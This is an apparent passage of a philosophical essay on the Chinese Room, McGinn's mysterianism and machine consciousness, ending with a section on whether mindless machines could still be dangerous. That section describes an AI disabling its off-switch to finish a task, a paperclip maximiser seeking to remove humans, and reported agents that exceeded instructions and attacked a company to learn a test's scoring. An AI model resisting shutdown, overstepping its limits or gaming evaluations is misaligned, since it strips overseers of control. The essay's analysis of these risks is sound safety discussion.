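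Searle then adapted the room to chess. A man who has never learned the game receives symbols that, unknown to him, represent positions on a board. He looks up what to do in a book and passes out other symbols. If the book is good enough, he wins, and the people outside wrongly think he understands chess. Searle concludes that Deep Blue did not understand chess either, and that the real contest was between Kasparov and a team of engineers.

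I think the chess version is weaker than the original. The word "hamburger" refers to something outside the room, and the man seems to have no access to it. A bishop is hardly more than the moves it can make, so a system that handles those moves perfectly may not be missing much about bishops. Deep Blue plainly lacked everything else Searle mentions, such as conscious attention to the board and thoughts about earlier matches. But that is a point about consciousness, whereas the 1980 argument was about understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the original argument doesn't directly support this shift. Someone could hold that a program creates understanding without consciousness.

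### Simulation and duplication

Searle's main objection was that Kurzweil confused simulating a thing with making one. A perfect computer simulation of the stomach will not digest a real pizza. Searle argued that a perfect simulation of the brain processes that cause consciousness will likewise not cause consciousness. He could already program his computer to print "I am conscious", but that output was not evidence of whether the computer was conscious.

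Kurzweil complained of a "distorted caricature" in a letter that The New York Review of Books printed in May 1999 with Searle's answer. He said he was talking about "functionally equivalent re-creation", not simulation or duplication. He argued that a properly designed artificial stomach would digest the pizza, and that surgeons were already replacing parts of the nervous system to treat deafness and Parkinson's disease. Searle, who had drawn the distinction between simulation and duplication, replied that "functionally equivalent" could mean either. He said his pocket calculator is equivalent to him, or better, at producing answers to sums, but not at producing the conscious thoughts that go with working them out.

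The artificial stomach doesn't help Kurzweil much, because it digests food through chemistry. If brains are like stomachs, an artificial brain will also need the right physical effects, and Searle readily said so. Dennett's refinery is a better example against Searle, because a running program really does control things. The dispute is about whether understanding and consciousness are more like digestion or control. Searle assumes they are like digestion, but the pizza example gives someone who thinks they are more like control no reason to agree.

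Kurzweil had also proposed replacing the brain gradually, one implant at a time. He asked at what point consciousness would stop if each implant preserved what the old part did. Searle answered that this abandons the book's thesis that we would be software, because an implant that does the work of living tissue is hardware with causal powers.

Kurzweil answered Searle's Chinese room with a version of the systems reply, in which the man is only the central processing unit and the understanding is spread across the program and the billions of notes he would have to make. He also thought the story contradicted itself, because a competent questioner would soon expose anything that really didn't understand a language. This prediction begs the question against Searle, who had stipulated that the questioner would not be able to tell.

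Moravec (1999), in *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil*, estimated that a person following the rules by hand would need perhaps 50,000 years to generate one second of intelligent conversation. At one step a second, that is about 1.6 trillion steps. He argued that at this scale the man is a cog in a vast paper machine, and that we should look for the understanding in the changing pattern of symbols on the paper. Searle answered a similar point from Kurzweil by saying that the example never depended on anyone being able to finish the task, because no amount of symbol manipulation adds up to meaning. But our sense that there is obviously nobody else in the room probably does depend on picturing a man with a book, and it is much harder to have an intuition about 1.6 trillion steps.

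### Intelligence in the eye of the beholder

Beneath the confusion about simulation, Searle saw another, between two senses of "intelligence". He distinguishes things like mountains and molecules, which would exist whatever anyone thought, from observer-relative features, such as a piece of paper's being a dollar bill, which depend on how people treat things. In The New York Review of Books, he argued that "intelligence" has both an observer-independent and an observer-relative sense. He is more intelligent than his dog in the observer-independent sense, because he has mental processes that the dog lacks. A calculator has no mental processes, so it has no intelligence in that sense. In the observer-relative sense, people can legitimately call a machine more intelligent than a person because it produces better results for their purposes.

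Searle treated computation the same way. Physically, a computer is a circuit in which voltages change very quickly, and those changes count as adding 2 and 2 only because people have assigned meanings to them. In a letter to The New York Review of Books about the biologist John Maynard Smith's 1990 review of a book by Roger Penrose, Searle went further and claimed that almost anything, including solar systems and beer cans, implements a program under some description. He had already used the Chinese Room to argue that meaning is not intrinsic to syntax, and he now added that syntax is not intrinsic to physics.

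Maynard Smith disagreed, answering that you can use a computer, but not a digestive tract, to simulate the weather or an aeroplane landing. This seems right, and it suggests that whether a device is a computer depends partly on what it would do with other inputs, which is not up to the observer.

The cognitive scientist Mark Bishop has turned Searle's point and a related one by the philosopher Hilary Putnam into a separate argument against machine consciousness, which he calls "Dancing with Pixies" in *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*. We can list the states that a supposedly conscious program passes through on one particular input, and match each one to a successive state of a rock. Under that mapping, the rock has performed the same computation. If the computation was enough for experience, the rock had the experience too, and so did every other object. Bishop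 finds this incredible and concludes that computation is not enough for experience. A defender of machine consciousness can reply that the rock matches only one run, and that no fact about the rock determines what it would have done with a different input. Moravec allowed that there might be minds in the rock, under interpretations far too complex for us to work out, and said that a counterintuitive implication doesn't refute an idea.

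Moravec also proposed that observer-independent experience comes from self-attribution. People attribute beliefs and feelings to one another, and an entity that can do this can also attribute them to itself, so it no longer needs an outside observer. The proposal is ingenious, but it probably wouldn't have persuaded Searle. If a machine's attributions are only attributions because we interpret them that way, the same is true of those it makes about itself.

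Searle called the distinction fatal to Kurzweil's entire argument. It threatens the promise of immortality, because nobody wants to become software that has no experiences. It threatens Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion much less, because that argument requires machines to be intelligent only in the sense in which Searle agreed they can surpass us.

### What he does not claim

In the same 1999 review, Searle assumed for the sake of argument that Kurzweil was right about everything he said about computing power and that computers "both can and will do everything he says". He claimed that these successes were irrelevant to questions about consciousness. In his 2014 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, he returned to the question of what such machines might do to us.

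Searle had little choice but to concede that a program could perform well, because the Chinese Room works only if its answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. It therefore can't also show that a program's answers would fall short. Bishop goes further, arguing that there will always be a "humanity gap", so that a person working with an AI will always be more powerful than the AI alone, and that there will therefore be no singularity. He cites the Chinese Room in support, together with his pixies argument and Penrose's argument that human mathematicians can see truths no program can prove. Only Penrose's argument is about something a machine would be unable to do. Bishop acknowledges that it has many critics, and if it fails, the other two don't show any limit on the machine's performance.

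Searle also does not rule out artificial minds. In 1980 he wrote that a machine could of course think, since we are machines of that kind. He allowed that Martians might have minds even if their brains were made of different stuff, and compared this to asking whether something with a different chemistry from chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis. He also considered the objection that engineers would eventually build devices with whatever causal processes the mind requires. His only complaint was that this changed the meaning of "strong AI". In the 1990 article he mentioned even silicon chips and vacuum tubes as possible materials, and said that whether only biological systems can think was "up for grabs".

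Maynard Smith attributed to Searle the view that a computer would not be conscious because it was made of transistors. Searle replied in The New York Review of Books that this was "not my view at all". He argued that a machine might not need neurons to be conscious but would need to match the brain's power to cause consciousness, just as aeroplanes do not need feathers but do need to overcome gravity as birds do. He gave Kurzweil the same answer nine years later, when Kurzweil accused him of believing that nothing could be conscious unless it squirted neurotransmitters.

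Fisher and Severini attribute an argument from biological evolution to Searle, but his argument has no premise about evolution. He also left open whether non-biological materials could produce minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes his broader conclusion as the view that minds must result from biological processes, which is stronger than what he wrote.

Searle held that consciousness is a natural feature of brains, as digestion is of stomachs, a view he called biological naturalism. In 1980 he wrote that mental content was as likely to depend on its particular biochemistry as lactation is. In 1999 he thought it very unlikely that we would produce consciousness in other materials until we understood how the brain does it, just as engineers had to understand the heart before they could build an artificial one. That judgement rests on our ignorance of how the brain produces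 consciousness, which research could remove.

Searle's caution about materials leaves open which systems could be conscious. Maynard Smith asked what consciousness depends on, if not on what the units are made of or how they are arranged. As an evolutionary biologist, he wanted to know what had happened between a world with no conscious organisms and a world with some. Searle answered that consciousness depends on the relevant causal powers, and he cheerfully admitted that it was a tautology to say another conscious system would need them. An engineer could not use that claim to determine whether a given chip has those powers.

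### The argument and language models

Schank's program worked from scripts that people had written, whereas a large language model learns from vast amounts of text. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that by 2022 such models could write college-level essays and pass entrance exams for graduate schools. Kurzweil predicted that people would soon notice if a system lacked understanding. If a system converses well, then either it has some understanding or Kurzweil was wrong about how easily we can tell.

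Searle's reasoning applies to language models with little change. They are neural networks, which he addressed in 1990, when the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland suggested that networks modelled on the brain might escape his argument. He imagined a "Chinese gym" full of men who speak only English, each doing the work of one node in the network. One man can do any computation that they can do together, only more slowly. In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, Searle allowed that a large enough gym might have mental features that its members lack, but said that this would have nothing to do with computation. For a modern model, the rule book would be a table of numbers and instructions for multiplying and adding them. A model with 100 billion such numbers does roughly two operations with each for every fragment of text it produces, so a man doing one operation a second would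 need more than 6,000 years per fragment.

Bishop extends the argument in the same way to a network that Google researchers trained on 10 million images from YouTube videos and that learned to pick out cats. He also cites other researchers' finding that they could make image-recognition networks misclassify a picture by changing it so slightly that a person wouldn't notice. This suggests that the networks were not recognising things as we do. But it is evidence from behaviour, and if mistakes count against understanding, their disappearance should count in its favour. Searle could not have accepted that inference. He told Kurzweil that once you know a computer works by shuffling symbols, its behaviour is "no evidence at all for consciousness".

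The neuroscientist Anil Seth took up the name "biological naturalism" in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). Like Searle, Seth challenges the assumption that computation is sufficient for consciousness, but he is more specific about what else is needed, arguing that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. On this view, AI is unlikely to become conscious if it develops along current lines, but conscious AI becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things.

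This begins to answer Maynard Smith's question, but it exposes Seth to an objection that Searle's tautology avoided. Being alive involves using energy, repairing damage, keeping an internal state within bounds and much else, and a critic can ask which of these matters and why. If it is something a machine could do, engineers can try to build a machine that does it. If it is the particular chemistry of living cells, Seth needs a reason to think that this chemistry contributes more than the functions it performs. A functionalist, who identifies mental states by what they do, will deny that it does. Kurzweil's scenario of gradually replacing the brain raises the same problem, because each new part would take over the functions of the old one without being alive.

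## McGinn's argument that consciousness is beyond our understanding

Searle could not say how the brain causes consciousness, but he expected neurobiologists to find out. The philosopher Colin McGinn thinks they never will. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (*Mind*, 1989), he argued that some natural property of the brain explains consciousness, but that we can't find out what it is because of the way our minds form concepts.

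This position is usually called mysterianism, which makes it sound more mystical than it is. Man Without Qualities' *Colin McGinn* (2012) quotes McGinn as saying that mysterianism only admits that our intelligence is a "local, contingent" product of evolution, built up from earlier forms that nobody would think all-knowing. He has long held this view. Kuhn's summary for Closer To Truth quotes him in 2000 calling the bond between mind and brain a mystery "that human intelligence will never unravel".

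### Cognitive closure

A type of mind is "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can't extend to grasping that property or understanding that theory. McGinn thinks of minds as biological products whose strengths and limits differ between species, so monkeys may grasp things that rats can't, and people may grasp things that monkeys can't. Monkeys presumably can't form the concept of an electron, but that doesn't make electrons unreal or miraculous.

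To show how a mind might recognise a problem it could never solve, McGinn imagines one that can form ideas only by copying what it has perceived, as the philosopher David Hume believed ours do. Such a mind could notice that the pressure of a gas at constant volume rises with its temperature, and wonder why, but it could never understand the explanation because it could not conceive of molecules. McGinn thinks we are in this position when we ask how the brain produces consciousness.

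### The argument step by step

McGinn first argues that consciousness has an explanation. Brain states cause conscious states, and unless we believe in miracles, they must do so because of some natural property of the brain, which he calls P. He compares consciousness to life. We know living things came from inorganic matter, so we assume there is a natural account of how this happened, even if no one ever works it out.

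He then considers two places where people might look for P, starting with consciousness itself. Through introspection we learn what a pain is like, but not how it depends on the brain, however carefully we attend to it. McGinn also argues that we can form concepts only of the kinds of experience we have ourselves. A man born blind cannot grasp what it is like to see red, and we cannot grasp what it is like for a bat to find its way by echolocation. A complete theory of consciousness would explain how a bat's brain produces the bat's experiences, and we couldn't understand that explanation without grasping what those experiences are like. He concludes that a complete theory is beyond us.

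The other place to look for an explanation is the brain. Anyone who looks at a living brain can see its shape, colour and texture, but not what its owner is experiencing. McGinn invites readers to imagine perceiving something there that would explain consciousness, and claims that they can't. He thinks this is because our senses present things as arranged in space, and no arrangement of parts in space seems like the kind of thing that could explain a feeling.

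McGinn acknowledges that this is not enough, because scientists often infer the existence of things that nobody can perceive. He therefore argues that we cannot infer P from observations of the brain either. When we introduce theoretical concepts to explain what we observe, he says, a "principle of homogeneity" keeps them close in kind to the observations. We might arrive at the concept of a molecule, for instance, by thinking of ordinary objects on a much smaller scale. Likewise, the best explanation of physical observations of the brain will be another physical fact. We will never have to mention consciousness to explain those observations, so we will never have to mention P either.

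McGinn thinks this conclusion should reassure us. If he is right, the way the brain produces consciousness is no more remarkable than the way the liver produces bile, and it only seems eerie because we can't grasp it. He suspects that P is fairly simple, because consciousness appeared early in evolution and exists across the animal kingdom. Language is far more advanced, yet we understand it better.

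McGinn thinks a large increase in general intelligence would not help us understand consciousness. Our descendants could have much bigger frontal lobes and still be stumped if they formed their concepts of the world from perception and introspection. The same would presumably apply to a superintelligent machine that formed its concepts as we do. McGinn allows that a very different mind might solve the problem easily if it could think about brains and experiences the way we think about numbers, but he leaves open whether such a mind is possible.

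### Where the argument may fail

The bat argument shows at most that we can't have a theory covering every kind of consciousness. We might still be able to explain our own.

The step about inference matters most, but it has a gap. McGinn considers only what we would need to explain physical observations of the brain. But researchers can also record which brain activity accompanies people's reports of what they see and feel, and they want to explain that connection. A new concept could be justified because it explains the connection, even if it adds nothing to our account of the brain's chemistry. McGinn would probably answer that concepts drawn from the physical or the mental can never explain how the two are connected. But this assumes that every concept we can form is drawn from one or the other, which he hasn't proved.

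Dennett (1991), in *The Brain and its Boundaries*, a review of the book in which McGinn reprinted the article, argued that scientists were already developing the concepts McGinn thought were missing. McGinn had written that an explanation would need a level of description between conscious experience and the physical hardware, and that inventing one was probably beyond us. Dennett called this an excellent description of the "software" level at which AI researchers and cognitive psychologists work. He complained that McGinn had worked out exactly what the missing concepts must be like but had not checked whether anyone had them.

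Dennett is right that nobody can discover the limits of science without looking at what scientists are doing, but he may not have found the missing explanation. A description of the brain's software might explain how people recognise faces and report pains, but McGinn and Searle would both deny that it explains why being in pain feels like anything. So Dennett's example weakens the claim that we could never form the concepts needed to explain consciousness, but it doesn't show that we already have them.

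Dennett also objected to McGinn's comparison with a monkey. A monkey isn't baffled by electrons, because it can't even understand questions about them. Dennett asked for a real creature that definitely understands a question but could never understand the answer. McGinn's example of a mind that only copies its perceptions is imaginary. His other comparison is with five-year-olds trying to understand relativity, but children grow up. Dennett's request is fair, although the lack of an example wouldn't prove that we can answer every question we understand.

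Dennett also argued that people don't think with their brains alone. An unaided brain probably couldn't master long division, but people with pencil and paper can, and language and computers have extended our powers much further. McGinn could reply that a pencil helps us use concepts we already have but doesn't supply new ones. That reply is less convincing for computers, because building them gave us the concept of software.

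*Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017) directly challenges McGinn by distinguishing between being unable to find a theory and being unable to feel that it makes sense. For example, Dennett quotes the physicist Richard Feynman as saying that nobody understands quantum physics, yet physicists have the theory and use it successfully. A correct theory of consciousness might leave us just as baffled. McGinn considered whether we might have the explanation and still feel that something was missing, because we know our brains through perception and our experiences through introspection. He answered that if God revealed P to us, the sense of mystery would go away. He may be right, but he has no way of knowing how an explanation he can't conceive of would strike him.

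Arias Domínguez (2019), in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta*, goes further and describes closure as an intuition with no premises for a critic to attack. This is a little unfair, because the principle of homogeneity is a premise that critics can attack. But much of McGinn's case depends on what he and his readers cannot imagine. Dennett counted seven uses of "seem" in one crucial two-page passage.

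McGinn's change of mind about free will suggests how unreliable such judgements are. In 1989 he said that the concept of free will was incoherent and that no unknowable property would rescue it. By 1993, as *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* recounts, he had added free will to the problems our minds cannot solve. If it is this hard to tell a problem we cannot solve from one that rests on an incoherent concept, we should be cautious about declaring consciousness permanently beyond our understanding. McGinn has made a good case that some truths may be beyond us and that the explanation of consciousness could be one of them, but not that it must be.

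### What McGinn says about machines

McGinn wrote an essay called "Could a Machine Be Conscious?" for a 1987 collection, two years before the *Mind* article. The article doesn't discuss machines, but it implies that if P is what makes a brain conscious, a machine that had P would be conscious too. McGinn never says that only living tissue can have P. Since he thinks we can't know what P is, he gives us no way to tell whether silicon could have it.

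Fisher and Severini attribute two kinds of argument to McGinn and Searle, an ontological one that non-biological intelligence is impossible and an epistemological one that we can never understand consciousness. McGinn's 1989 article contains only the second. He does say that consciousness is a product of evolution, but he uses this to argue that it must have a natural explanation, not that only evolution could produce it. Fisher and Severini also explain the philosophers' pessimism by saying that the concepts of intelligence and consciousness were poorly theorised. This understates McGinn's pessimism, because it leaves open the possibility that our theories will improve, and he thinks they never will.

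McGinn's reviews of Kurzweil are more hostile to machine minds. In the 1999 review, according to Tech Monitor, he objected to the assumption that we can build a conscious machine while we know so little about how brains produce consciousness, however powerful computers become. His praise for Searle's Chinese Room argument suggests he also thought running a program isn't enough for understanding. But that doesn't commit him to ruling out machine minds altogether, since Searle didn't rule them out.

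The mystery McGinn describes may extend from consciousness to meaning. *Too hard for our kind of mind*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor's review of McGinn's book in the London Review of Books, lists among McGinn's main theses that if we can't explain how matter becomes conscious, we can't fully explain how a thought comes to be about something either. On that view, we could never completely settle whether a language model means anything by its words, because we don't fully know how we mean anything by ours.

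In 2013, McGinn reviewed Kurzweil's *How to Create a Mind* for The New York Review of Books under the title "Homunculism". Kurzweil had proposed that the secret of human thought is pattern recognition. McGinn notes, in the extract in Berfrois' *Mind Out*, that this echoes Kurzweil's achievements as an inventor of word-recognition machines. The review's title refers to the mistake of explaining what a person does by imagining little agents in the head who do it. Piippo (2013), in *Neuroscience and the Homunculus Fallacy*, quotes McGinn's complaint that even sober neuroscience textbooks describe bits of the brain as processing information and receiving messages.

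Joe Herbert, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, objected in a letter to The New York Review of Books that assemblies of neurons do recognise and understand things. He said nerve cells process information in the sense that they send each other signals whose exact form determines how the next cell responds. He compared the way the brain generates the mind to the way wings enable flight. McGinn replied that it is the bird that flies, not its wings, and that neurons likewise enable people to think and read but do neither themselves. He held that information is always information to some conscious agent, so we can describe a telephone system as processing it only because there are people on the line.

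Herbert and McGinn are partly using "information" differently. Still, McGinn's point is a problem for Kurzweil. If recognising a pattern is something a conscious person does, then saying that neurons do it doesn't explain how anyone comes to be conscious. But neither this point nor anything else McGinn says in these writings shows that machines can't be conscious. On this view a chip understands nothing, but neither does a neuron, and people understand a great deal with brains made of neurons. McGinn argues that computation isn't enough for consciousness and that we don't know what would be, and he adds in his reply to Herbert that we are "all out of our depth".

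### Building without understanding

McGinn's 1999 complaint about Kurzweil was right if he meant that our ignorance gives us no right to be confident of building a conscious machine. But he may have meant that our ignorance prevents us from building one, which doesn't follow. Conscious animals evolved without anyone understanding consciousness, and parents produce conscious children without knowing about P. Engineers can also train a neural network to do things that they don't know how to program by hand, and often can't explain afterwards how it does them.

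None of these examples proves that we could build a conscious machine. Evolution and parents work with living cells, and P might depend on something about those cells. Neural networks show that engineers can produce an ability without understanding it, but McGinn and Kurzweil disagree about whether consciousness would come with the ability.

Still, parts of McGinn's position make it easier to imagine somebody succeeding by accident. He thinks that in some respects consciousness needs less biological engineering than certain complex movements do. If so, a process with no foresight might produce it by chance. The process might equally well produce a machine that uses language brilliantly and feels nothing, since he regards language as a separate and more difficult achievement. He also told Herbert that the mind's activities depend completely on brain activity. An exact working copy of a brain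 should therefore be conscious, even if its makers had no idea why. They wouldn't know, though, which parts they could safely leave out or replace.

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad is just as pessimistic as McGinn about explaining consciousness, but he doesn't think this prevents us from building a conscious machine. In *Can a machine be conscious?*, Harnad (2003) defines a machine as any causal physical system. People are machines by this definition, so some machines are conscious, and the question is which kinds. He thinks a robot with abilities indistinguishable from ours could probably feel, but that we could never be sure it did, or explain how or why.

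### Agnosticism about machine consciousness

Tom McClelland, a philosopher at Cambridge, holds that we can't tell whether a machine is conscious and may never be able to. He defended this view in the journal *Mind & Language* in December 2025. SciTechDaily reports that he thinks both sides in the debate take a "leap of faith". One side believes that anything with the right functional organisation will be conscious, whatever it is made of, while the other believes that consciousness needs the right kind of biological processes. McClelland says there is no evidence for either claim and no sign that enough will emerge.

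McClelland sees no reason to trust common sense about whether AI is conscious, because it evolved in a world without artificial creatures. He is sure that his cat is conscious, and he admits that he bases this on common sense, not on science or philosophy.

McGinn asks how consciousness arises and never doubts that people have it, whereas McClelland asks which things have it. McClelland is also less pessimistic. He calls himself a "hard-ish" agnostic, meaning that he considers the problem formidable but perhaps not insurmountable. He thinks a workable test is at best an intellectual revolution away, while McGinn believes that minds like ours are incapable of such a revolution.

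But the two questions are connected. In people, consciousness goes together with many features, including living cells, a certain pattern of connections and the ability to talk about feelings. A machine might have only some of these. To know whether it was conscious, we would have to know which of them mattered, and that is very close to knowing what P is. So if McGinn is right, McClelland should probably be a hard agnostic rather than a "hard-ish" one.

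Many experts are more confident than either of them. Schwitzgebel reports in *AI and Consciousness* that Chalmers argued in 2023 for about a 25% chance of conscious AI within a decade. In the same year, a team that included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio found "no obvious technological barriers" to conscious AI on a wide range of mainstream scientific views. Hinton said in a 2025 interview that AI systems were already conscious. Schwitzgebel himself thinks that the experts don't know and won't know. Their disagreement is some evidence for this, though disagreement alone doesn't show that nobody has the right answer. The finding about technological barriers also depends on one of those mainstream views being correct, and McGinn would say that none of them is.

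McClelland distinguishes consciousness from sentience, which involves experiences that are good or bad for whoever has them, and he doesn't conclude that we should treat every chatbot as though it might suffer. A self-driving car that consciously experienced the road would be a huge discovery, but he thinks it would make no ethical difference if the car had no feelings about where it was going. Members of the public have sent him letters in which their chatbots plead that they are conscious, but he worries more about prawns. There is growing evidence that prawns can suffer, people kill around half a trillion of them every year, and testing a prawn for consciousness, though hard, is much easier than testing a machine.

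## Whether a machine without a mind could still transform the world

Searle thought a great deal depended on whether a machine is conscious. In October 2014 he reviewed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Floridi's *The 4th Revolution* for The New York Review of Books, under the title "What Your Computer Can't Know". Bostrom had warned that a superintelligent machine might destroy humanity. Searle answered that a computer could not set out to destroy anyone because it could not want to.

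### The argument from motives

MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, quotes the central passages. They amount to this argument:

1. The danger is that a superintelligent computer will set out on its own, from malice, to destroy us.
2. That danger is real only if the malice is real.
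3. Nothing can have real motives unless it is conscious.
4. Computers are not conscious.
5. So there is no real danger of computers rising up and killing us "all by themselves".

Searle's claim that computers are not conscious comes from his earlier work on the Chinese Room and on computation as observer-relative. He wrote that people design computers to behave as if they had beliefs and desires, but that nothing psychological lies behind the behaviour. In his view, superintelligent computers would have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency".

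He conceded that it was easy to imagine a conscious person programming robots to kill every human being in sight. He also accepted that behaviour is enough for many purposes. If a computer can fly aeroplanes, drive cars and win at chess, he asked, "who cares if it is totally nonconscious?" He made an exception for malice, which he thought required consciousness. But a computer that can fly an aeroplane without being conscious could also crash it.

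Some readers found the argument reassuring. Levine, in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, concluded that our best computers are no more likely to rise up than our tables and chairs, because computers won't want anything. They would not object if we changed their instructions to keep ourselves in charge. He recommended worrying about what people do, such as causing climate change. *Theoretical Unification of the Fractured Aspects of Information* (2024) similarly argues that only conscious systems with a will and the ability to set their own goals can compete with humanity. McGinn also praised the review in a letter to The New York Review of Books, but only for its treatment of information and computation, and he did not mention the argument about danger.

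### Danger without malice

The first premise misdescribes Bostrom's position. His definition of superintelligence is "noncommittal regarding qualia", the felt qualities of experience. In a footnote that MIRI quotes, he added that a superintelligent machine could have thoughts that are really about things. He disagreed with Searle on this point, but said it seemed irrelevant to his book. Searle's review doesn't mention either passage.

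Other people do fear a hostile machine. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the reasoning in debates about AI risk, attributes to four speakers the idea of an uprising like those in *The Terminator* or *Frankenstein*. It also attributes to four speakers the different argument that a superintelligence need not be conscious or resemble a human mind, so people may fail to recognise or predict what it does. Critics still conflate the two. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes advocates of AGI as expecting artificial consciousness and superintelligence to arrive together and threaten our species. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), however, calls it a common misconception that a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from ours, would have to be conscious to threaten us.

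The AI researcher Stuart Russell described the risk from AI without appealing to consciousness. AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk* quotes him as saying the concern is "simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". He meant decisions whose expected results score highly on some measure. A human designer presumably chose that measure, but it may not match what people value. Russell also argued that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep itself running and to acquire resources, because both help it complete its task.

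Russell gave the first problem a mathematical form. When a system controls n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, where k is less than n, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. Suppose a program divides 100 hectares between wheat and woodland, and its objective counts only the wheat, so that n is 2 and k is 1. Every hectare of trees leaves one less for wheat, so the best score comes from 100 hectares of wheat and no woodland, even though the objective doesn't penalise trees. Wladawsky-Berger (2022) reports that Russell calls the usual way of building AI, in which people supply a fixed objective and the machine pursues it, a mistake. Such a machine benefits us only if we write the objective down completely and correctly.

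The same kind of calculation can be used to answer Levine's point that a computer would not object to our control. A program might rank plans only by their chance of completing a task. If there were a 10% chance that its operators would switch it off before it finished, a plan that left the switch working would have a 90% chance of success. If a plan that began by disabling the switch had a 99% chance, the program would select it without feeling resentment or having any idea of freedom.

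Searle considered only two cases, a person who programs robots to kill and a machine that decides to kill from its own motives. He left out the person who programs a machine to do something harmless and gets a result that nobody intended. MIRI gives a real, small-scale example. In 2012, faulty trading software at the firm Knight Capital made millions of automated trades in 45 minutes and lost $440 million, though the software had no motives.

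These replies show that a machine could be dangerous without being conscious, but not that it probably will be. Russell's statement about self-preservation is too strong, since a designer might build a capable system that gives no weight to staying switched on. One speaker in *Why They Disagree* likewise says that the risk depends on design. The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom MIRI also quotes, has a better sceptical argument than Searle's. He says that intelligence is the ability to find means to a goal, which is different from wanting something, so a very intelligent robot need not want to depose us. MIRI accepts the distinction but answers with Bostrom's example of a machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. Even that machine would, in many situations, have a reason to acquire unlimited resources and remove threats to itself. Whether real systems would take that reasoning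 so far depends on how people build them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes a 2023 review of the evidence by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that this kind of power-seeking poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

### Desires and "z-desires"

A defender of Searle might object that Russell's argument still assumes motives, because only something with real desires can pursue a goal. *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, by the mathematician Olle Häggström, answers this objection. Häggström accepts, for the sake of argument, that computers have no desires, and calls whatever plays the same part in them "z-desires" (z for zombie).

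He first considers a computer that duplicates the outward behaviour of a person's brain, which Searle had admitted was possible in principle. The person can form a new desire, such as for Manchester United to win the league or for humanity to die out. The duplicate must be able to form the corresponding z-desire, or it would not duplicate her behaviour.

His other example is an ordinary chess program. It assigns a value to each position it might reach, and it adjusts the formula for those values by playing many fast games against versions of itself. After enough games it may give a high value to positions with certain pawn structures and both rooks on the same file. It will then start moving its rooks there, though no programmer told it to. The program does this even if, as on Searle's view, it has only a z-desire to double its rooks.

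Häggström then applies this to Bostrom's imaginary machine, which people have built to make as many paperclips as possible. The machine works out that humans would try to stop it, and forms a z-desire to be rid of them. It would have to understand (or z-understand) the whole world, which is far more than a chess program does with its few fixed rules. That is a good reason to doubt that anybody will build such a machine soon. But the chess program falls short because it lacks general ability, and Searle's argument gives no reason to think that only a conscious machine could have that.

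In *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2014) objected to Searle's remark that if we don't get the inner processes right, "the behavior that results is irrelevant". Hibbard argued that the danger of AI lies in its behaviour. Searle's remark makes sense in its context, which was how to build an artificial brain, but it would be a bad guide to safety. Hibbard pointed out that Google had gone to great lengths to make its self-driving cars safe. He also listed dangers that involve no malice, including a machine that deludes itself about what it observes and one that modifies the people whose approval it is meant to earn. He thought human rivalry makes all these dangers worse, because people using AI to compete with each other will be careless.

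Searle's claim that computation is observer-relative doesn't rescue the argument either. *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence, almost, but not quite [biology]* (2017) quotes a passage from the review in which he accepted that the changes in a machine's electronic states are "absolute or observer independent". Those changes turn a motor or open a valve, so an autopilot would keep moving the flaps even if everybody stopped regarding it as a computer.

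The writer Magnus Vinding, in *Consciousness*, raises a different objection to Bostrom's neutrality. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including general wisdom and scientific creativity. Vinding argues that no unconscious system could meet this definition. He reasons that wisdom includes judging how much suffering matters, which requires knowing what suffering is like, and that the science of the mind needs observers who can report their own experiences.

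Vinding may be right about knowledge, since an unconscious system that wrote about pain would be repeating or recombining what others had reported. But his examples come from ethics, philosophy and the study of the mind, and a system could be very bad at all of these and still design better chips than any engineer. Good's intelligence explosion requires only the ability to design chips. If anything, Vinding's point is a reason for more concern, since few people would want a machine in charge that was brilliant at engineering but did not understand suffering.

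### If Searle is right about every computer

Four years before Searle's review, Chalmers said that systems producing apparently superintelligent outputs will transform the rest of the world, "whether or not these systems are truly conscious or intelligent". The claim doesn't depend on computers ever understanding, wanting or feeling anything, so people who agree with Searle about minds can accept it. Floridi, who also denies that machines can think, wrote in a letter to The New York Review of Books that the pressing problem is what these machines are becoming able to achieve.

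Automated research would go on much the same even if the machines doing it had no minds. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. On Searle's view the model understood none of this mathematics, but a proof that passes the check is still valid, and mathematicians can build on it. If no person ever studies a machine's proof, then on his view nobody knows why the theorem is true. That would be a strange and perhaps disappointing kind of science, but engineers could still use the results.

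A machine's lack of a mind would make little difference to its effect on the economy. A company that buys a translation or a tax return pays for the result, so it can replace the translator with a machine that doesn't understand the words. How many jobs this affects depends on the machine's ability and cost. Searle's argument matters mainly where customers care whether whoever serves them has a mind. Hibbard imagined computers that provide constant companionship to everyone. A lonely person might feel cheated to learn that her companion had never had a thought about her, though she might keep talking to it.

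Machines without minds would not cause fewer accidents. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, described AI agents that went outside their instructions during a test and attacked a real company, apparently to learn how the test's scoring worked. The damage needs repair whether or not the agents were literally trying to learn anything.

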